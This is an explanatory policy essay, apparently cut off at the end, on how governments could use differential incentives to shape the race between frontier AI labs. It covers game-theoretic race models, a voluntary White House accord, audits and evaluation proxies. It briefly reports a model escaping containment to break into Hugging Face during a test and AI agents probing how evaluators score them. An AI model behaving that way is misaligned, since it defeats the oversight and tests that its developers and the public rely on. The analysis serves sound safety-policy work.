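# Differential incentives for AI developers: how governments can favour some labs and countries over others without a general ban

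## What differential incentives are and whom they act on

A differential incentive is a government measure that treats AI developers or countries differently according to what they do or who they are, so that some gain an advantage over others. For example, a tax credit for safety research lets a company that does a lot of it pay less tax than a rival that does little. Governments have long used similar measures outside AI, such as subsidies for electric cars and lower tariffs for friendly countries. In AI, the idea appeals mainly to people who think the present course is dangerous but don't want to stop development, or don't believe anyone could.

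The companies affected are mostly frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the most capable level. People in the field also call them "labs", although they are large businesses. Compute is one of the main things they compete for, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train AI models and run them for customers. Compute is physical, and its effects are felt locally. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* (2026) reports that American towns have objected to new data centres because of their electricity demand and effect on utility bills. A government can see data centres even when it struggles to see what a lab is researching, and it can supply, tax or withhold what goes into them.

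Besides differential incentives, a government worried about AI could use a general ban, a uniform rule or a voluntary pledge. A general ban stops an activity whoever carries it out. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. A uniform rule allows the activity but puts the same duty on everyone. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires every chatbot provider, careful or reckless, to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. Under a voluntary pledge, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, each company decides whether to join and how hard to try.

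A differential incentive leaves an activity legal and companies free to choose, but makes some choices more advantageous than others. Suppose a government sold computing time at half price to any lab that let outsiders test its models before release. A lab could refuse, but it would pay twice as much for computing time as labs that agreed.

Differential incentives are hard to separate from uniform rules and legal duties in practice. A uniform rule costs more for a firm that has to change its practices than for one that already complies, so it also gives the compliant firm a slight advantage. And if labs needed half-price computing time to stay in business, they could not refuse the tests, and the incentive would have nearly the same effect as a legal duty.

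The effect of a measure depends heavily on whether it targets a lab's conduct or its identity. Any lab can earn the cheap computing time by opening its models to testers, so the offer may change how labs behave as well as how they rank. A Chinese lab that cannot buy American chips because it is Chinese can't lift the restriction by behaving differently, so the restriction may slow it down but gives it no reason to be more careful.

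### What such a measure can change

An incentive can affect which company leads, which country leads, and how each company divides its resources between speed and safety. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, with only money and physical limits to hold either back. Most incentives affect both races, whether or not the government intends it.

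Changing which company leads is worthwhile only if labs differ in how careful they are and the leader's choices matter more than everyone else's. Both conditions are plausible but not obvious, and a government that picks the wrong lab will have used public money to fund a worse outcome.

A government can change how a company divides its resources without picking a winner. A lab that tests a model for another month gives up a month of sales, and perhaps its lead. This loss is part of the safety tax, the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer (nobody pays it to the government). A subsidy for testing makes the extra month cheaper. The design of an incentive matters because labs respond to the marginal incentive, which is what they gain or lose by doing a little more. For example, a fixed prize for every lab that publishes a safety policy gives labs a reason to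 publish one but no reason to do more.

The case for government intervention rests on externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than those who decide on an activity, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. A lab that hurries keeps much of the profit from being first, but if its hurry leads to a catastrophe, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in it. The catastrophe risk that one developer's speed imposes on others is the hazard externality. Because of it, even well-informed managers will tend to go faster than is best for everyone if they weigh only their own company's gains and losses.

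Even well-intentioned labs face competitive pressure. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted the government to step in. Experts told the magazine that no company could credibly slow down by itself, since it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The labs wanted the same terms for every company at the same time, with some way to verify that a slowdown was happening. This is closer to a uniform rule than to a differential incentive.

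Governments seeking national leadership in AI use a different set of tools. Some, such as export controls on chips, hold rivals back, while others help allies and domestic firms. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation promoted exports of AI technology to allies and rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Such promotion can raise sales for American developers generally, but it does little to make any one of them more careful unless the government chooses among them based on their conduct.

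These aims can conflict, as an invented example shows. Suppose Lab A, a careful American company, is three months ahead of Lab B, a careless American one, and nine months ahead of the best lab in a rival country. If the government gives Lab A enough cheap compute to move it forward by three months, Lab A will be six months ahead of Lab B and a year ahead of the foreign lab.

If Lab A spends the whole gain on testing, the grant looks like a success. Its next model comes out on the original date, better tested, and nobody reaches a dangerous capability any sooner. If Lab A releases early instead, the frontier moves forward by three months. Lab B may cut its own testing to catch up. The foreign government now sees a gap of a year instead of nine months, and may well respond with more money and fewer precautions. So the grant can put the better company ahead and still speed up the race between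 countries.

A duty to test for three months before release would make both American labs more careful, but it would also cut the American lead over the foreign lab to six months if the foreign lab had no such duty. Someone who thinks the main danger is a careless American company will accept the smaller lead, while someone who thinks the main danger is a Chinese lead probably won't. A good part of the disagreement over particular policies is about which of these dangers is greater, so it helps to know which one a policy's supporters have in mind.

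### The parts of a measure

Every differential incentive includes a benefit or a burden. In the example of cheap computing time, the benefit is the discount, and whether labs take the offer depends on how large the discount is relative to the safety tax. A lab that would lose $500 million by delaying a release for outside tests will not do so to save $50 million on computing.

An incentive also needs a condition, which can be too vague or too precise. "Let outsiders test your models before release" doesn't specify how many outsiders, for how long, or with what access, so labs can meet it with little effort. If the condition is very precise, labs know exactly what they have to do, but also exactly what they can leave out.

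Somebody has to judge whether a lab has met the condition. This could be a government agency, a court, a purchasing officer or a private auditor. An auditor paid by the lab has a reason to be lenient that a civil servant does not, although the civil servant may know much less about AI.

Finally, some developers and countries are beyond the measure's reach. A lab abroad might be outside the government's power, and a lab with its own data centres might have no use for cheap computing time. Leakage occurs when activity moves to those developers or countries. If strict conditions at home lead customers, engineers or investors to go to a lab that does not face them, the government has moved some of the risk without reducing it. Leakage is rarely total, and a measure can still be worth having, but any estimate of its benefits that leaves out leakage will be too high.

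### Favouring technologies and favouring developers

An earlier form of the idea is "differential technological development", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom doubted that anyone could indefinitely prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. They should therefore try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. For instance, Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology to be in place before many powers could attack with it. The 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied the principle to AI.

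Bostrom's principle ranks technologies, whereas the differential incentives discussed here often rank the organisations that build them. If a government pays for better methods of detecting deception in AI models and the results are public, every lab can use them, including the careless ones, and officials don't have to decide whose managers deserve trust. The main worry is that the research may have other uses. Training models on human feedback, for example, began largely as safety work but also helped make chatbots very profitable.

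A government that favours a developer supports everything the developer does. Money is fungible, so cheap compute for a careful lab's safety team frees up other compute for the team building the next model. The lab can also change, since it may acquire new managers, new investors or a threatening rival, and it will still have the advantage it received.

The two approaches overlap. A tax credit for safety research favours a technology, but most of the money goes to the labs that do most of that research.

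### The voluntary baseline in late 2026

Any new incentive in the United States would add to federal arrangements that are almost entirely voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their public release. Developers may decline to take part (Newsday, 2026). In a September letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of policy advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework, which was still confidential. The secrecy is a practical problem as well as a democratic one, because developers cannot work towards a standard they have not seen.

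The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, with one page of text and one of signatures. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). More recent White House statements list Musk's company as SpaceX.

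Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and auditing, which Mascellino sets out:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
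- An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes a separate assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal requirement, but the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

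Zuckerberg appears to have been the main author of the AI industry pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Meta chief began thinking about a pact at a state dinner for the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and sent round a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch but neither company signed, and that the text set no penalties or timeline.

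The accord is a very weak incentive. The government did not reward signing or penalise refusal. The condition is loose, and companies that would have to meet it helped to write it. Each company hires its own auditor. The accord does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer. It may even slightly encourage lax audits, because a signatory can keep its commitment by hiring an undemanding auditor and avoid the expense and embarrassment of a rigorous audit.

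The accord also required little that was new. The six companies already followed several of its practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), but their safeguards did not always work. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in had got round a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. Independent checks could help with such failures. They might also make rivals less afraid of one another, since game-theory research summarised in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) found that competing firms can slow down together if they have enough trust and transparency.

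The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Tougher bills are before Congress, but it has passed none.

The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has since adopted its charter. On 15 October it gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned labs that they would not tolerate late incident reports, but the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

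On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company would therefore meet the auditing deadline by hiring an auditor on time, even if the auditor produced no report for two years.

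## How competition between developers changes what an incentive does

A lab decides how fast to move partly by guessing what its rivals will do, so a measure aimed at one lab also affects the others. If a tax slows Lab 1, Lab 2 may slow down too because it is less worried about falling behind, or it may keep its pace and take the lead. Economists have published several models of this, most of them in 2026, and the models differ on what Lab 2 will do. A simpler model makes the reasons for the disagreement easier to follow.

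### A toy model with two labs

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Labs 1 and 2 choose speeds x₁ and x₂ and compete for a prize V, such as the profits from dominating the AI market. Each lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed, so Lab 1 wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A disaster that destroys the prize for both labs happens with probability d(x₁ + x₂)/2, where d measures how dangerous speed is. The government charges t for each unit of speed, perhaps through a tax on training compute.

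Lab 1 therefore expects to make

V × [x₁/(x₁ + x₂)] × [1 − d(x₁ + x₂)/2] − t × x₁

and it speeds up until a little more speed stops paying. Setting the derivative with respect to x₁ to zero gives

x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = d/2 + t/V.

On the left is the extra chance of winning from slightly more speed. On the right is what the extra speed costs as a fraction of the prize, with d/2 for the added risk and t/V for the charge. If both labs face the same charge, they settle at the same speed x. The left side becomes 1/(4x), so

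x = 1/(2d + 4t/V).

With d = 0.8, the results are as follows. The chance of winning assumes that no disaster happens.

| Government measure | Lab 1's speed | Lab 2's speed | Risk of disaster | Lab 1's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.625 | 50% | 50% |
| Charge of 0.1V on both labs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40% | 50% |
| Charge of 0.1V on Lab 1 only | 0.49 | 0.62 | 44% | 44% |
| Subsidy of 0.1V to Lab 1 only | 0.82 | 0.61 | 57% | 57% |

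Charging only Lab 1 achieves a bit more than half the risk reduction of charging both labs. Lab 1 falls behind, and Lab 2 hardly reacts. A national charge would have this effect if Lab 2 were a foreign company. This estimate is fairly optimistic, because the model leaves out customers and engineers who could move from Lab 1 to Lab 2.

The common charge leaves each lab's expected profit unchanged at 0.25V, because the lower risk to the prize exactly offsets the payment. When Lab 1 pays alone, its expected profit falls to about 0.20V and Lab 2's rises to about 0.31V. A lab can therefore sincerely support a charge on every lab while opposing one that applies only to itself.

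The subsidy in the last row is a crude version of helping a trusted lab win. It makes Lab 1 the favourite but raises the risk by seven points. The model assumes that both labs are equally dangerous at a given speed, which supporters of the subsidy would deny. But Lab 1 would have to be much safer than Lab 2 to offset the added risk.

A fixed payment, such as a prize for publishing a safety policy, leaves the risk at 50% because it adds the same amount to a lab's profit at every speed. A flat tax on the winner's profits doesn't change the risk either. It lowers V, but V drops out of the formula when there is no charge, since a smaller V gives a lab less to gain by hurrying but also less to lose in a disaster.

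A fixed sum does slow labs down if they receive it only when no disaster has happened. Promising each lab a quarter of V on those terms would reduce speeds to 0.5, the same speed as under the common charge, because each lab would risk losing a sum that it couldn't increase by going faster.

The model leaves out a great deal. In it, the labs choose once, at the same time, and can't observe each other. There is no safety research, so they can be careful only by going slowly. Nobody gains from having AI sooner, so two labs acting together would develop it very slowly. Harm to people outside the labs doesn't count.

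### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work on AI races starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of skill and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, so the safety tax comes directly off the score. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise there is a disaster.

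How much caution a team gives up depends on e, its enmity towards the other teams, and μ, the range over which the teams' skills can vary. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little. In the simplest version, no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, and each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If e falls to 0.5 and μ stays at 1, two teams take every precaution.

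Governments can influence enmity between teams without deciding which team is the most careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share discoveries, agree on common aims and merge into joint projects. Guaranteeing the losers part of the winner's gains ought to reduce enmity too, provided the teams care more about money than about whose values the AI serves.

### How much of the race the prize explains

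Labs race partly to win a prize and partly because each ignores the harm that a catastrophe of its own would do to the others (the hazard externality). The economist Gan (2026) tries to separate the two in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Arriving early makes a lab more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it, since a year's head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

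Delay can reduce risk in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan works out how large a cut in cumulative hazard a lab would need before it accepted one more month of delay. For an industry under a common rule, the answer is the monthly discount rate r, or 0.25%, since waiting for the money is the only cost. For each of N racing labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term is N times r because each lab counts only one Nth of the hazard it creates. The second term is the pull of the contest. With Gan's numbers they come to 0.75% and 7.5%, so a racing lab demands a cut in hazard 33 times as large as the industry would demand under a common rule.

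The table gives some of Gan's results.

| Gan's scenario | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
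| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint value. A government that held capability research to 0.06% of compute for nearly six years would come very close to imposing a ban. A legislature might more plausibly pass the version with a delay of up to 12 months, which leaves the catastrophe risk at 47%.

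Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes labs count all the hazard they create, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The contest and labs' disregard for hazard multiply each other's effects, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard will take bigger risks for the same prize.

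The row where the contest is half as decisive may be the most useful for designing incentives. A government could make the contest less decisive by making it easier for customers to change supplier, so that a lab that came second by a few months would still have a business. A smaller prize also helps in Gan's model, though not in the toy model, because each lab in Gan's model has other value that it would lose in a catastrophe.

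These figures are assumptions or results calculated from them. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also takes from that example a 40% risk under a safety-case regime, and uses it to set how productive safety research is. Gan then assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and chooses κ to produce that result. The 18 months is therefore an input, and the 69 months follows from the inputs. Gan acknowledges that the contest's importance is also partly an input, since the contest has to account for whatever speed the other forces can't.

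The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes racing labs choose a 50% research share. Gan cites forecasts for this period with medians from 9 to 18 months, so the failure covers a good part of that range. If κ keeps its original value, labs still race, but they put 95% of compute into research.

The calibration also fails if the catastrophe probability at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the hazard externality would then push labs past 50% without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers find median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan's probability should be higher than theirs because it is conditional on a full-speed takeoff, but a reader who still puts it at 10% can't use the model to blame the contest. Even at 25%, the contest explains only 44% of the gap on average, and the hazard externality explains the larger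 part.

### More safety work at an unrestricted speed

The White House accord calls for controls and audits but doesn't restrict how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because a lab that signs gains as much from a month's lead as it did before. The accord might still get labs to do more safety work. In the model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. If audits made safety research more productive instead, faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit.

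Labs probably have less room to respond in this way than they do in Gan's model. In the model, a lab can spend 25% of its compute on safety and 75% on research, leaving none for customers, because revenue from customers doesn't count towards its payoff. Real labs need that revenue to pay for compute. Gan also doesn't model the quality of the audits, so the result shows the accord's effect on speed but is little evidence of whether auditors will catch a dangerous AI model.

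### The number of competitors

If having fewer labs reduced risk, a government could do some good by encouraging mergers or supporting only two labs. Gan's results strongly suggest that it does, with a 53% risk for two racing labs and 81% for four. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share, so each lab takes a smaller fraction of that hazard into account. Gan also models a version that instead holds the hazard of each lab's own work fixed. Labs may then slow down as others join, but total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five that Gan considers.

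Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result from different assumptions. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

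Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to have negative value for them. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the school of two of the authors, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the same situation a "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss. Its model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything.

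Subsidies that give every firm more resources always bring AGI forward, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, but with many firms they make it more dangerous. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The same grant could help in an industry of two labs and do harm in an industry of six, and nobody knows what the real critical number is. Jensen and colleagues have studied a related question, how compute prices affect safety.

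Competition doesn't raise the danger in every model. In one version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and skill far more important than corner-cutting (μ = 5), the formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and about 1.3% for five. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may release too early to gain the advantage of moving first, but may also hold back so that a rival tries the technology first. The race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are closely related.

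A policy of having fewer labs would also benefit the leading firms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that critics of government intervention expect it to protect these firms and their profits. The race models can't resolve this objection because they mostly leave out the prices customers pay and entirely leave out the political influence of a two-company industry.

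A government could also add a competitor of its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public AI project that put safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome in some conditions, partly because private firms would become more cautious in response. This works only if the public project stays cautious, and a government that founded one out of fear of China might well race as other labs do.

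### When one lab holds back

A lab might slow down alone because it accepted a subsidy or made a public promise. UChicago Harris reports that competitors should then slow down too if the commitment is credible, and that this can leave every firm better off. In the toy model, however, Lab 2 barely responds to a small slowdown by Lab 1, and neither lab can raise its profit by committing to a different speed in advance.

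According to Gan, how rivals respond to a small slowdown by one lab depends on the ratio of the prize to the value each lab keeps if it loses. If the ratio is above N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs, rivals slow down too. If it is below that, they speed up. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four, so one lab's restraint is more likely to make rivals speed up when there are more labs.

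When one lab holds back, the others' chances of winning rise, which has two opposite effects on their incentive to hurry. A short lead changes a lab's chances most when those chances are near even. In a crowded field, every lab starts with a low chance, so the rise brings the remaining labs closer to even and gives them more to gain from hurrying. But a lab that already expects to collect much of a large prize gains proportionally less from a slightly better chance.

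Gan's three labs have a ratio of exactly 3, so they don't react to a small change, but they do react to a large one. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the level under the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The catastrophe probability falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. The restrained lab would give up nearly all its capability research, so a government would have to pay it a great deal.

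In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance at any speed up to a maximum and can change speed at any time in response to each other, so the outcome depends heavily on what each expects the other to do. Safety (the state of alignment research, for example, or the readiness of institutions) improves at a steady rate below that maximum. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays level with safety or behind it. Beyond that point, a disaster may end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, permanent racing isn't stable, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At levels in between, racing and pacing are both stable, and both firms would prefer pacing.

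Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this middle range. A firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety and waits for its rival to catch up. If the rival then slows too, both are safe permanently. If the rival always races, the first firm has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its expected value is 0.3396 per unit of starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is about 1.5%, so in this case a fairly small payment for slowing down would have been enough to end the race.

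Even when efforts to pace development succeed, the trailing firm works at full speed until it catches up. A government is therefore unlikely to get its most careful lab to both slow down and stay ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Gan about the effect of safety progress. In their model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that advances only as fast as safety does can then move almost as quickly as one that races. In Gan's model, faster safety progress makes labs race faster. Fudenberg and Koh assume there is no danger below a certain level of capability, which safety work raises, whereas Gan assumes safety work reduces a danger that never quite disappears. Gan's assumption seems more realistic for current safety methods, which are imperfect at every level of capability.

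*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence from a game in which people raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. They found no evidence for either prediction.

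Players were, however, more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and more likely to switch to Safe if their opponent had just played Safe. This fits the idea that restraint can spread, although the researchers looked for the pattern only after their predictions had failed. The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, the player behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a lab that copies a rival's haste adds to a danger they both share. The experiment can't show whether sharing the danger would make people more careful.

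### What rivals can see

Governments could reward openness, for instance by giving cheaper compute to labs that report their progress, because a lab can respond to a rival's restraint only if it knows about it. But Armstrong and colleagues found that information about teams' skill makes a race more dangerous. For two teams with μ and e at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% when nobody knows anyone's skill and 67% when everybody knows everyone's. A team takes full precautions when it can see that it is far ahead, but cuts corners when it sees a rival close behind.

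Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion by assuming that firms can hide their progress until they release a product. A firm can then race in secret while its rival keeps to the agreed pace, and by the time the rival notices, the firm has a permanent lead. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing is stable only if the delay before release is short enough. Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, could make this possible by working inside a lab.

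The two results are compatible because only the 2026 model lets firms respond to each other's choices. Teams in the 2013 model decide once, so a team that learns its rival is close expects to gain by cutting corners, and it cannot respond to the rival's restraint with its own. Real labs release models every few months and can usually respond to each other, but perhaps not near the end of a race, when one last advance might decide the winner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reports a similar result, in which verification slows the race during development but makes it less stable in the final "breakout" stage.

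Labs could also publish their findings instead of only reporting their progress. In Gan's model, if every lab published every capability finding immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. There would be no contest because no lab could get ahead, and each lab would take the whole hazard into account because its work would move all of them towards danger together. Gan doesn't expect real releases to have this effect. A lab has a head start until it publishes, and it can keep its best work private. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model doesn't include, can also read the findings.

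Being able to see a rival stop also tempts a firm to wait for the rival to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose decisions to stop are permanent. If each sees the other's decision immediately, both stop before the technology passes a certain level, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. If detection is slow, a firm that stops loses ground to a rival that hasn't noticed, and endless racing can become stable. Faster detection reduces this problem, but it also reduces what a firm loses by letting the other stop first.

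Trust matters as well as speed of detection. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined it, and he answered "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens when two firms are willing to stop if the other does, but each suspects that its rival would never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes, even when each would have stopped if it had been sure the other would too.

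## Deciding which developers deserve favourable treatment

A government that wants to reward careful labs has to identify them first. It can't observe how much a lab's work adds to the chance of a catastrophe, so it has to use a proxy, something observable that tends to go along with safety. The main candidates are the lab's spending on safety, the procedures it follows, its models' test results, and the number of accidents it has had.

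### What a government can measure

Spending is the easiest proxy to build a subsidy on, because a tax authority can read it from a company's accounts. But it doesn't measure results, so a lab that solves a problem for $10 million looks worse than one that spends $50 million and fails. Labs also decide which work to book as safety work, so they might qualify by relabelling what they already do. People outside government can see even less of this spending. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine AI companies, doesn't assess what they spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

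The White House accord calls for procedures. An auditor can read a lab's safety framework, confirm that the lab has a testing team and ask who has the power to stop a release. But a lab can adopt a procedure, collect the reward and then ignore or change the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified danger levels. The institute's reviewers also found that xAI had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but had no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release.

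An auditor would therefore need to look at decisions as well as documents, for instance by checking whether a failed test had ever delayed a model. This takes a good deal of access, and most outside evaluators have not been able to see developers' live internal systems, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

Evaluations examine the model itself. Testers might ask it to plan a cyberattack, or give it a chance to deceive its supervisors, and record what it does. Labs usually run these tests themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that labs publish about their models, and classes 68% of the evaluations as internal. Some of the outside evaluators received money from the developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI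 Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often have little time and see only part of what they need.

A reassuring test result can mean that a model is safe, that it is weak, or that the testing was not thorough. If a government paid labs for low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, much of the money would go to labs whose models are behind the frontier. The payments would also discourage elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full abilities, because a lab that does this well finds more dangerous capabilities. A lab could also game a test by training its model on similar questions. AI agents have also sought information about how evaluators were scoring them.

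Testing does little good if the lab ignores the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, covers 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They judged that 179 showed a significant risk in an identifiable model or developer. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate fix and crediting it to the finding.

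That figure probably overstates how often labs do nothing, because a lab may fix a problem without announcing it. But a government relying on public evidence couldn't tell such a lab from one that had ignored the problem. The government might do better to reward documented repairs than good scores, because a lab could then benefit from a test that went badly.

Incidents are closer to actual harm than the other measures, but the worst ones are too rare for counting them to be useful. Suppose one lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 4% chance. The first has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years, and the second has an 82% chance, so the government can learn very little from a clean record about which lab it is dealing with. Smaller accidents are more common, but their number depends on how many customers a lab has as well as on how careful it is.

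A lab is usually the first to know about an accident, ahead of victims, journalists and officials. Rewarding labs for having few incidents therefore partly rewards them for keeping quiet. Rewarding prompt reports would be safer, provided that hiding an incident left a lab considerably worse off than admitting to it.

### The federal testing agreements

The United States already has an office that tests frontier models, housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

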